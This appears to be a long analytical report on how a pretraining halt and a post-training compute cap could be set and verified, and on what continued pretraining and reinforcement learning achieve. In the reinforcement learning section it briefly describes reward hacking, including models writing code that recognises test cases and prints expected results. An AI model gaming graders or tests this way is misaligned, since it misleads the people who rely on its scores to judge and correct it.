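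If a limit is set as a fraction of a model's pretraining compute, the number of parameters cancels out. For a model of any size, a third of its pretraining compute is enough for next-token training on a third as many tokens as in pretraining, or for reinforcement learning on a quarter as many. Such a limit is a reasonable way to decide when a modified model needs its own documentation, but it would be a strange basis for a halt, because the models with the most pretraining compute would get the largest allowances.

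### What inspectors could measure

To check a developer's FLOP estimate for reinforcement learning, inspectors would need to know how many tokens each model generated, graded and trained on. Wilhelm and Kao recorded token counts for every run and want researchers to report the compute for rollouts, updates and grading separately. A treaty body could require the same breakdown, with an extra entry for discarded rollouts.

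Inspectors would then need to confirm that the chips did what the developer declared. The methods that Scher and colleagues list in Article VII include cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, monitoring devices built into the chips, and rerunning part of the declared work. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on the speed of connections between chips, and three include rerunning declared work.

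The simplest measurement is an upper bound on a facility's compute. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so a run at the post-training cap needs at least 28,000 chip-hours at that precision. A small facility that ran for fewer chip-hours than that could not have exceeded the cap. The bound is almost useless for a large facility, since 100,000 H100s could in principle complete the run in 17 minutes. The run would use little more than 1% of the facility's daily capacity, and total power consumption would hardly show whether that share was used for training or for answering users. MIRI notes that large runs are much easier to notice, and gives the example of a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips.

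Network traffic is more informative. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher explained that during pretraining, groups of chips, perhaps 64 in each, process different pieces of text. After every step, the groups exchange the changes they have calculated for the weights, which produces heavy traffic between them. When the same chips answer users' questions, each group can work almost alone. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the connections between groups, which would make a large training run very inefficient but barely affect ordinary use.

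Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from ordinary use because much of it consists of generating rollouts, in which the model processes a task and produces an answer as it would for a customer. During generation, the groups of chips exchange little data. Only the updates require them to exchange large volumes of weight changes. By the 8 × parameters rule, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. That share rises to more than three quarters if the developer discards nine out of ten rollouts, and a grading model adds more inference. Generation also takes up a larger share of the chips' time than of the FLOP, because a model has to generate tokens one at a time but can train on all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

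Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary use in that it changes the model's weights with every update. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) mentions methods for verifying that chips run only approved models. He suggests them for a future in which someone has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model and governments have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training. The methods would also help enforce a post-training cap, because a model with altered weights would no longer match the approved version. This would require monitoring ordinary use much more closely than the draft treaty otherwise requires.

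Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a small part of it on other chips and comparing the results. Scher thinks that if a small part matches, the whole run probably would too. Pretraining suits this method because the text is fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text partly at random, so a repeat would produce different rollouts. The developer would have to save either the random choices or the rollouts, including discarded ones if those count towards the cap.

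Inspectors also have more to check under a treaty that allows some training than under one that allows none. Barnett would permit runs that are small or have a narrow, safe purpose, but then monitoring has to confirm that only the approved work is running. For a medical run, inspectors have to detect the training and also know which model the company is training, on what data, and for how long.

None of this is ready for use against a determined government. Scher called the research early-stage and said that today's chips are not secure enough to report on how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues think developing sufficiently secure chips would take two to five years. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident that inspectors could prevent violations in a monitored facility, partly because inspectors could always shut the facility down. Barnett points out that switching off the chips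 also ends the economic benefits of the models people are still allowed to use. Governments would be reluctant to do that over a suspected fine-tuning run, so in practice a post-training cap would depend heavily on developers' records and inspectors' ability to check them.

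## Further training on medical, scientific and code text

During a pretraining halt, a company that wanted a medical or scientific model would start from an existing general model. It could continue pretraining on text from the field, fine-tune on worked examples, or do both in that order. Researchers have found that the resulting model can be better only in that field, better at other tasks too, or worse at them. The result depends largely on the text, how good the original model was, and how much general material the developer mixes in.

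### From web pages to a specialised model

The developer first has to find enough text. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe collecting it for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a small program to distinguish mathematical web pages from others, using 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection and 500,000 other web pages. They ran the program over 40 billion pages and kept the ones that scored highest. Then they looked for websites where it had selected more than a tenth of the pages, marked the mathematical parts of those sites by hand, and retrained the program on the larger set. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. They also removed passages that overlapped with test questions, so that the model couldn't score well just by remembering them.

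Training a model on poorly chosen text about a subject can make it worse at that subject. Shao and colleagues trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different mathematical collections, for 150 billion tokens each. Their own collection raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 2.9% to 23.8%. Another collection, mostly research papers, left that score almost unchanged, at 2.7%, and cut the score on a Chinese school test from 12.3% to 1.2%. That collection held only 8.9 billion tokens, so the model went through it about seventeen times, and the repetition may have caused some of the decline.

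The developer also chooses the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. By the end of pretraining, the rate is usually a small fraction of its peak. To teach the model a lot of new material, developers raise it again over hundreds or thousands of steps and then bring it back down. With larger steps, the model learns more about the new field, but the weights it relies on for everything else also change more. Training on legal text alone reduces the error on legal text, but that error doesn't reflect any loss of skill in chemistry or French. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

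The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing some general pretraining text into the new material. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. After a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text with 10% replay, its log-perplexity on general text was 0.125 higher and it scored 6.7 points lower on general tests. For rough scale, OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08, although OpenAI measured on different text. More replay reduced the forgetting, but the model learned less law.

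Thede and colleagues got a better trade-off by choosing the mix during training. At each step, their software scores candidate legal passages by how much the model still has to learn from them, and general passages by how much worse the model has become at predicting them since training began. It then trains on the highest-scoring passages. For the same progress in law, this reduced the rise in log-perplexity to 0.071 and the loss on general tests to 4.9 points. The method needs a second model, trained only on the legal text, to estimate what remains to be learned. Scoring two candidates for each passage used also adds about 4 FLOP per parameter per training token to the usual 6.

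Replay may help in the new field too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text let a model learn its target task from as little as half the data. But the paper reports that replay is no substitute for including the specialist text in the original pretraining, which would no longer be possible under a halt.

### EvoLM

Most studies of further training start from a published model whose earlier training is partly secret. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training more than 100 models from random weights, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on educational web pages, continued on mathematical ones, fine-tuned on worked mathematics problems and finished with reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on mathematics and four other kinds of task: logic, reasoning about code, reading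 tables and commonsense questions.

One experiment started with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens. Copies of it had continued pretraining on 50 billion more tokens each, in different mixes. These copies, and one with no continued pretraining, then had the same fine-tuning.

| General text, billion tokens | Mathematical text, billion tokens | Score on school mathematics |
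|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0% |
| 0 | 50 | 19.3% |
| 1.6 | 48.4 | 16.2% |
| 8 | 42 | 21.0% |
| 16 | 34 | 15.2% |

The best mix contained 16% general text. Qi and colleagues recommend a replay budget of around 5%, but 8 billion tokens is 5% only of the original 160 billion. Oddly, a little replay did worse than none, which may be partly due to chance. The table is good evidence that mathematical text helps, but weaker evidence for any exact recipe. Without replay, scores on general language tests fell gradually as the mathematical text increased. With 8 billion tokens of general text, they stayed higher at every training length tested.

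With replay, the fine-tuned model's accuracy in mathematics rose from about 5% after 2 billion mathematical tokens to 12% after 32 billion, but levelled off fairly soon, by 42 billion. Although the training was narrow, scores on the four other kinds of task rose and levelled off in a similar way. Continued pretraining also made the later stages of training more useful. Without it, reinforcement learning sometimes lowered the scores, and the more mathematical text the model had seen, the more reinforcement learning helped.

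When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned repeatedly on the same 100,000 examples, mathematics scores rose until about the eighth pass, but scores on the other tasks peaked after two to four passes and then declined. When they added more examples instead, mathematics scores kept improving up to 400,000 examples, while the other scores went up and down.

These models are tiny, and a frontier model would probably not stop improving at 32 billion tokens. After the same pretraining and the same mathematical text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.0% in mathematics, compared with 12.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model. The pattern of fast early gains followed by a plateau seems more likely to carry over to frontier models than the exact numbers.

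### Medicine

The early results for medicine were discouraging. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. The team chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested the differences for statistical significance. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. The team then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. After this, the medical models were 1.6% ahead on average in medical knowledge, but had no significant advantage on clinical notes. A likely reason is that the general models' training data already included much of the same medical literature.

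Newer medical models compare better with their starting models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate against one another. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for the general Gemma 3 model it was built on. The larger Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its starting model on questions with checkable answers (0.598 versus 0.603) but clearly better on open-ended ones (0.568 versus 0.516).

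A newer general model can outperform a specialist. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two small medical models beat the models they were built from by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a general model without any medical fine-tuning, had the best average in the comparison. During a halt, there might be no newer general models, so specialist training would matter more than it does now.

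Those comparisons cover only medical tasks, but Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, also measured performance on non-medical tasks. They fine-tuned six general models on about 600,000 medical questions and answers (150 million tokens) and tested three existing medical models. The table shows how many points each model's average score changed from that of its starting model.

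| Medical model | Starting model | Medical tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-MeditronFO | Apertus-8B | +13 | −6 |
| EuroLLM-9B-MeditronFO | EuroLLM-9B | +11 | −4 |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Apertus-70B | +7 | −13 |
| OLMo-2-32B-MeditronFO | OLMo-2-32B | +5 | +2 |
| MedGemma-27B | Gemma-3-27B | +3 | −3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | Gemma-3-27B | +1 | −8 |
| EuroLLM-22B-MeditronFO | EuroLLM-22B | +1 | −1 |
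| MediPhi | Phi-3.5-mini | −1 | −3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Meditron | Llama-3.1-70B | −1 | −25 |

Only OLMo-2 improved on the general tests, and only slightly. The other eight models got worse, often because they became worse at following instructions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' version of Gemma dropped from 76% to 53% on a test of that skill but only from 65% to 62% on MMLU-Pro, the broad exam. Llama-3.1-70B-Meditron fell from 66% to 24% on MMLU-Pro, while its scores on medical exams rose a little. A model that had forgotten that much would probably have done worse in medicine too, so this one may have had trouble with the answer format.

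Developers can repair much of this damage by mixing a small share of general examples into the training data. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used 10% general examples, Apertus-70B recovered about two thirds of what it had lost and kept most of its medical gain.

Some of the medical gain came from distillation, because OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the training examples. On questions with known answers, it had up to eight attempts to get each one right. GPT-OSS-120B itself averaged 62.5 on the medical tests, above every model in the table. Distillation brings weaker models closer to a stronger one, but it is less clear that it would improve the strongest models.

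Stronger models seem to gain less from medical text. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) further pretrained models on 5.1 billion words of German medical web pages, going through the text twice. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 49.7% to 56.3% on German medical tests, but a 24-billion-parameter one improved only from 71.9% to 73.5%, a gain about the size of the standard error. The models also lost some of their ability to follow instructions. Blending their weights with those of the original models partly restored this ability, but the blended models were wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

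On this evidence, more medical text from the public web would add little to a frontier model. Hospital records and unpublished research could add more, because the model would not have been trained on them.

### Mathematics and code

Further training on mathematics looks better for general ability. Shao and colleagues trained a DeepSeek coding model on another 500 billion tokens. Mathematical web pages made up 56% of the mix, code from GitHub 20%, research papers 10%, general web text 10% and mathematical code 4%. They reported large gains in mathematics, as well as improvements on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that mostly need several steps of reasoning. They concluded that the training had strengthened general reasoning.

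That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. MMLU includes mathematics and science questions, so a model can score higher on it without reasoning better about other subjects. The training mix also included about 50 billion tokens of general web text, and the starting model had specialised in code and may still have had a lot of general knowledge to learn. The later EvoLM results support the same conclusion for small models, and they are easier to interpret because Qi and colleagues controlled the earlier training.

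The coding model had itself started from general weights. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained its general 7-billion-parameter base model on 2 trillion more tokens to make version 1.5. The new model scored 49.1% on MMLU, compared with 36.6% for an earlier coding model of almost the same size that hadn't started from the general model. On competition mathematics it scored 24.7%, compared with 19.2%, and on one programming test the two were nearly level, at 60.4% and 60.6%. These results show the advantage of building a specialist on general weights, but not whether code improved the general model, because the comparison is with another coding model.

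Later work is evidence against treating code and mathematics as one domain. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes controlled experiments on models pretrained from scratch on data from a 10-trillion-token collection. Adding pure code lowered performance on mathematics benchmarks by 14.38%. Adding mathematical data improved performance on competitive programming by up to 37.11% but reduced performance on code reasoning by up to 17.30%. Earlier studies had found that mixing code with ordinary text helped with logical, scientific and legal reasoning. The new experiments concern pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about further training of a finished model, but they suggest that improving one technical skill can weaken a closely related one.

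### Science

The scientific models involve much larger training runs. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a model built on Qwen3-235B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The laboratory continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, over half of them scientific. It used AI agents to search and filter web pages, which raised the share of useful material in its target fields from about 2% to over 50%. It also converted many scientific PDFs into text. The laboratory then trained the model to handle images and measurements, and finished with reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task.

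According to the laboratory, Intern-S1 beat leading closed models at several specialist tasks, such as planning how to synthesise a molecule, and was competitive with other open models in general reasoning. Its training probably improved its scientific ability a lot without seriously harming its other abilities. But comparing it with rival models doesn't show whether its general reasoning was better or worse than Qwen3's, and nobody can tell from the finished model how much of the gain came from the scientific text and how much from reinforcement learning.

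The report also shows that open models had improved quickly on popular general tests but made little progress in chemistry and materials science. In medicine, by contrast, a new general model often does as well as a specialist one. Notations for molecules are rare on the web, so general models have trained on few of them, but they have probably trained on a great deal of medical text. If a halt allowed further training on scientific text, models could therefore make real progress in chemistry, even if the same amount of medical text achieved very little.

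### Why mathematics might carry over further than medicine

One possible explanation is that mathematics pages contain worked solutions, and predicting the next line of a solution is practice at reasoning step by step. This kind of reasoning is also useful in logic puzzles and programming. Much medical text consists of facts about diseases and drugs, which are of little use outside medicine. The poor results from research papers partly fit this explanation, since papers often leave out steps that a textbook would include. Pure code may leave them out too, because a program usually contains the solution without the reasoning that led to it.

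If this is right, the form of the text matters more than its subject. Detailed diagnostic reasoning, in which a doctor weighs one explanation against another, might carry over to other tasks better than a list of symptoms. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues included step-by-step rationales in their examples, but most of their models still got worse at general tasks. They used supervised fine-tuning with little or no general text, so forgetting may explain the decline more than the medical content does.

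The difference between the subjects could also come from the choice of models. The positive results for mathematics come mostly from small models with weak general skills, while many of the medical studies used larger, better models that had less to gain. None of these studies trained copies of the same strong model on equal amounts of medicine, mathematics and code, with the same replay, and gave them the same broad tests. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect training on mathematics to carry over more to other skills, but not to estimate how much more.

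### When continued pretraining becomes a new run

No fixed number of tokens separates continued pretraining from a new pretraining run. Shao and colleagues even used a learning-rate schedule modelled on DeepSeek's pretraining. If a halt defines a new run as one that starts from random weights, continued pretraining never counts as one, however long it goes on. A developer could train an old model on 15 trillion fresh tokens and get something very close to a new model, at about the cost of training one from scratch.

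Developers already do a milder version of this. Intern-S1's further training used 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The language part of Intern-S1 uses about 22 billion parameters per token, so the text training took roughly 6.6×10^23 FLOP, more than six times the post-training cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

DeepSeek's two runs are a real example of successive training whose compute MIRI's draft doesn't add together. By the usual formula, training the coding model on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.3×10^22 FLOP, and training the mathematics model on 500 billion took about 2.1×10^22. Each run is below MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP, but their total is slightly above it.

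An exemption for medical or scientific training would create another problem, because good practice requires mixing in general text to prevent forgetting. Nearly half of Intern-S1's 5 trillion tokens were not scientific. A company could call a run medical, add 2 trillion tokens of general text, and do a great deal of ordinary pretraining. The exemption would need to limit the general text as well as the total.

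A developer can also enlarge the model. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a successor with a trillion parameters, four times the size of Intern-S1, whose experts started from Intern-S1's weights. The successor wasn't trained from scratch, but it is arguably a different model. A halt that allowed this would let developers keep building larger models as long as they reused weights from existing ones.

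A halt would also interrupt some pretraining runs. Qi and colleagues compared models that had completed a short pretraining run with checkpoints, or saved copies, from the same point in a longer one. After both had trained on 40 billion tokens and been fine-tuned, the completed model solved 2.97% of the easiest competition problems and the unfinished one solved 1.37%. The completed run had finished lowering its learning rate, which probably explains much of the difference. A company that had to stop partway would therefore want permission to finish, and might describe the remaining tokens as continued pretraining of an existing model.

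A halt can avoid most of these arguments by counting all later training of an existing model as post-training, as MIRI's draft does, but it still needs a suitable limit on that training. The European Union's threshold for modified models, a third of the original compute, would be far too high. In EvoLM, training on 50 billion further tokens, 31% of the original pretraining and so just under that threshold, more than tripled the model's score in school mathematics.

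## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and what more of it buys

Continued pretraining needs billions of tokens of new text, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates the text it trains on. Developers would probably put much of their effort into this kind of reinforcement learning during a pretraining halt.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a program that finds clashing appointments in a hospital calendar. The developer has a set of tests, each with a calendar and the correct list of clashes. The model writes eight programs, which differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A checker runs all eight on the tests and gives 1 point to each of the two that pass every test and 0 to the other six.

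What the model learns from each attempt depends on how it did compared with the others. Shao and colleagues introduced this method, called group relative policy optimisation, for their mathematics model. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. Training makes every token in the passing programs a little more likely and every token in the failing ones a little less likely, in proportion to the advantage. All the tokens in a program share its advantage, so a pointless line in a passing program is reinforced as much as the line that solved the problem. Over many attempts, useful lines appear in passing programs more often than pointless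 ones do, so training reinforces the useful lines more overall.

To keep one batch from changing the model too much, the method compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the program. Once that ratio leaves a set range, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The updated model then writes the next batch. Earlier methods typically trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would score. Using the group average instead saves the memory and computation that the second model needed.

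The size of the push depends on how many of the eight attempts pass:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a passing attempt | Advantage of a failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

When few attempts at a question succeed, training strongly reinforces the ones that do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. As a model improves, it passes its old tasks more and more often, until they stop being useful.

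DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run of this kind. The company trained DeepSeek-V3's base model without any worked examples, on 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, and its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, because it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

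*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts this run at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the chip-hours used in pretraining. Its share of the FLOP was probably smaller. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. On that assumption, the run used between 2×10^22 and 7×10^22 FLOP. That is below the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, although inspectors would still have had to approve the run.

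### Which tasks a program can check

DeepSeek's checks were simple. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For programming contest problems, the model's code was checked with a compiler and a set of test cases. Some scientific questions can be checked the same way, such as those whose answer is a number or a chemical formula. A proposal for a new experiment can't be, because somebody has to carry out the experiment or judge the plan.

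Medicine has some checkable questions too. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam or compare a diagnosis with the one in the patient's record. But the record may be wrong, and a lucky guess that followed dangerous reasoning would get full marks. Much of a doctor's work has no single correct answer, such as choosing a treatment for a frail patient with three illnesses or explaining the risks of an operation. Training on this work needs a grader, usually a second model.

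For general requests, DeepSeek trained graders called reward models. To build one for helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained the grader to score the winners higher. It also matched the lengths of the winning and losing answers so the grader wouldn't learn to prefer long ones.

Such graders make mistakes, and reinforcement learning often trains models to exploit them. The score then keeps rising while the answers stop getting better, which developers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because more of these steps could lead to reward hacking. For reasoning tasks it avoided neural graders altogether. Models can also exploit programs that check answers, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints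 the expected results. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks, and reward hacking was one of the interviewees' main concerns.

This makes long reinforcement learning runs harder in medicine than in mathematics. A hospital might get a useful gain from a few hundred steps with a good grader, but running ten times as many steps wouldn't be safe without a better grader.

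### A curve that flattens

Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure what extra reinforcement learning achieves. Most runs started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model usually made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Every 100 steps, the team measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection.

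After an initial rapid rise, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the pass rate at which the curve flattens out. When C equals C_mid, the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the climb is, and was about 2 in one set of runs with the team's best method. With B at 2, the model has made 80% of its total gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times, and 99% by ten times, so compute beyond that adds little.

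The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of the run. It predicted a plateau of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

The plateau applies only to one model trained on one set of problems. In most runs, the model went through the whole set in about 1,500 chip-hours. A run of 16,000 chip-hours therefore repeated the same problems roughly ten times, so it isn't surprising that the gains ran out.

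Several changes raised the plateau. Giving the model up to 32,000 tokens for each attempt, instead of 14,000, slowed learning at first but led to a better final score. Larger batches had the same effect. Dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time also helped. In an early version of the method, calculating the final token probabilities at higher numerical precision raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61, though this made little difference to the same model once the rest of the method had improved. Many other choices, including how to scale the advantage, mainly changed how fast the model reached its plateau.

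Using a larger model gave the clearest improvement. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance leveled off at a much higher point. A developer's potential gains during a halt would therefore depend on which models it had already pretrained.

The study is the best public evidence on these gains, but it mostly covers mathematics, and its models are small by frontier standards. A run that also included programming problems gave similar curves for both subjects. If the same pattern holds for larger models, a company can't steadily improve a model just by running the same training for longer. It would have to keep changing the tasks, the method or the length of the attempts, and each change would bring further gains for a while.

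### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model work for longer, which uses more inference compute (the compute spent on running a model). Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

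He started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for training compute and the other for inference compute, and both cover an increase of about 100-fold. Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

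The training line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Training needs four, a factor of 10,000, while inference needs two, a factor of 100. Calculating from the rounded percentages gives about 4,300 for training instead of 10,000, so the estimate is rough.

Ord checked the figure against a chart from the launch of OpenAI's next model, o3. On another version of the AIME, a 10,000-fold increase in training raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. He also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3 on tests of programming and science. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in training, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, so the comparison is only weak support.

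Reinforcement learning looks even worse when compared with pretraining. Ord estimates that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining, about the gap between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, would take roughly a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This is the least reliable step in the argument because it relies on two estimates of how pretraining trades off against inference, one of them from a study of board games.

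Reinforcement learning has still improved models for little extra compute, because developers started with so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total by a factor of 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were equal for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading developers were close behind. He expected that a further increase of 10 or 100 times might bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which scaling reinforcement learning would require large increases in total compute.

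### Why the returns might be poor

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers an explanation based on how much information the model gets from each token. Late in pretraining, each token of text still gives the model about 3 bits of information that it couldn't predict. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail gives at most one bit, however long the attempt was. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and a difficult software task might take a million tokens.

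These are upper limits, as Ord says, and some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful to a programmer than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's forum comment. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth but adds little breadth. Whether he is right depends on how well those skills transfer to other tasks.

A commenter on *How well does RL scale* (2025), the online version of Ord's essay, found a gap in this explanation. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient throughout, the graph would shift sideways but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if each unit of compute became less informative as training went on.

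Ord pointed out that the length of R1's attempts grew linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over roughly 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic graph. The commenter agreed, but still expected the gap with pretraining to be smaller than Ord estimated. He thought that developers had increased compute faster than the supply of good tasks, and that the slope would improve as they spent more on tasks.

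### What the critics accept and what they dispute

Another commenter objected that inference compute can't replace training, because a model's performance eventually levels off however long it works. Reinforcement learning raises that level. An early version of Grok 4 with little reinforcement learning probably couldn't match the finished model by working 100 times longer. Ord agrees that training lets a model make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. But he argues that the developer then has to pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model.

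Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also accepts that much of the gain depends on longer outputs, but disputes how long the added cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI thinks the cost of a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a new frontier ability that is expensive when it first appears would become affordable fairly soon.

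Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the compute figures from its original graphs, there were few data points, and o1 and o3 came from a time when reinforcement learning used too little compute to be worth optimising. By Epoch AI's reading, the best method that Khatri and colleagues tested has more than twice the slope of ordinary group relative policy optimisation. That would be enough to close Ord's gap between training and inference, which is a factor of two in slope. But the tests used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the method might not do as well in a frontier run.

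The exact factor is very uncertain, but how gains scale with compute matters more for a halt. In both OpenAI's graphs and the fitted curves, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 improves results about as much as going from 10 to 100, until the curve flattens.

### How quickly spending grew

Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that, by one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining after eight months and is ten times as large after a year. From then on, growing it means growing almost the entire training budget, so Epoch AI thought the pace could last little more than a year. Epoch AI also suspected that developers couldn't build suitable tasks any faster.

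Public figures for 2026 are scarce. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-software company Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold for its model Composer 1.5, using the same pretrained base. The company reportedly used more compute for this than for pretraining the base. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, thinks post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the leading developers as well. One company's coding model doesn't establish that, though it may be true. Ord notes that developers are reluctant to give these figures.

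If the Cursor figure is right, the company has passed the point where Ord said that scaling would become expensive, but the figure doesn't show that the gains have slowed. Stronger frontier models in 2026 don't refute Ord, because their developers didn't rely on reinforcement learning alone. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining and can scale it again. Ord has also said that his main claim is only that adding compute will help AI progress less than it used to, not that progress will slow overall. A long pretraining halt would be a much better test of this claim than 2026 has been.

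### What would have to keep growing

Compute would have to grow by a similar factor every year. On Ord's slope, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 15 percentage points on a test like the AIME, as long as the model starts in the middle of the range. Epoch AI says the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning compute grew at that rate, scores would rise by about 10 points a year. A halt would also free the chips used for pretraining. If pretraining had taken half of the compute, reinforcement learning compute could double, for a one-time gain of only 4 or 5 points.

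A fixed cap on post-training would end this growth. A developer already at 10^23 FLOP could improve a run only by making better use of the same compute.

New tasks matter at least as much. Developers need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and the tasks have to get harder as the model improves. Developers usually buy or build these tasks as environments, which also include the software the model works in and a way to grade the results. An environment might be a copy of a company's sales database with a list of reports to file. Barber and Denain found that environments for this kind of office work were growing quickly, but that quality was hard to maintain as production increased.

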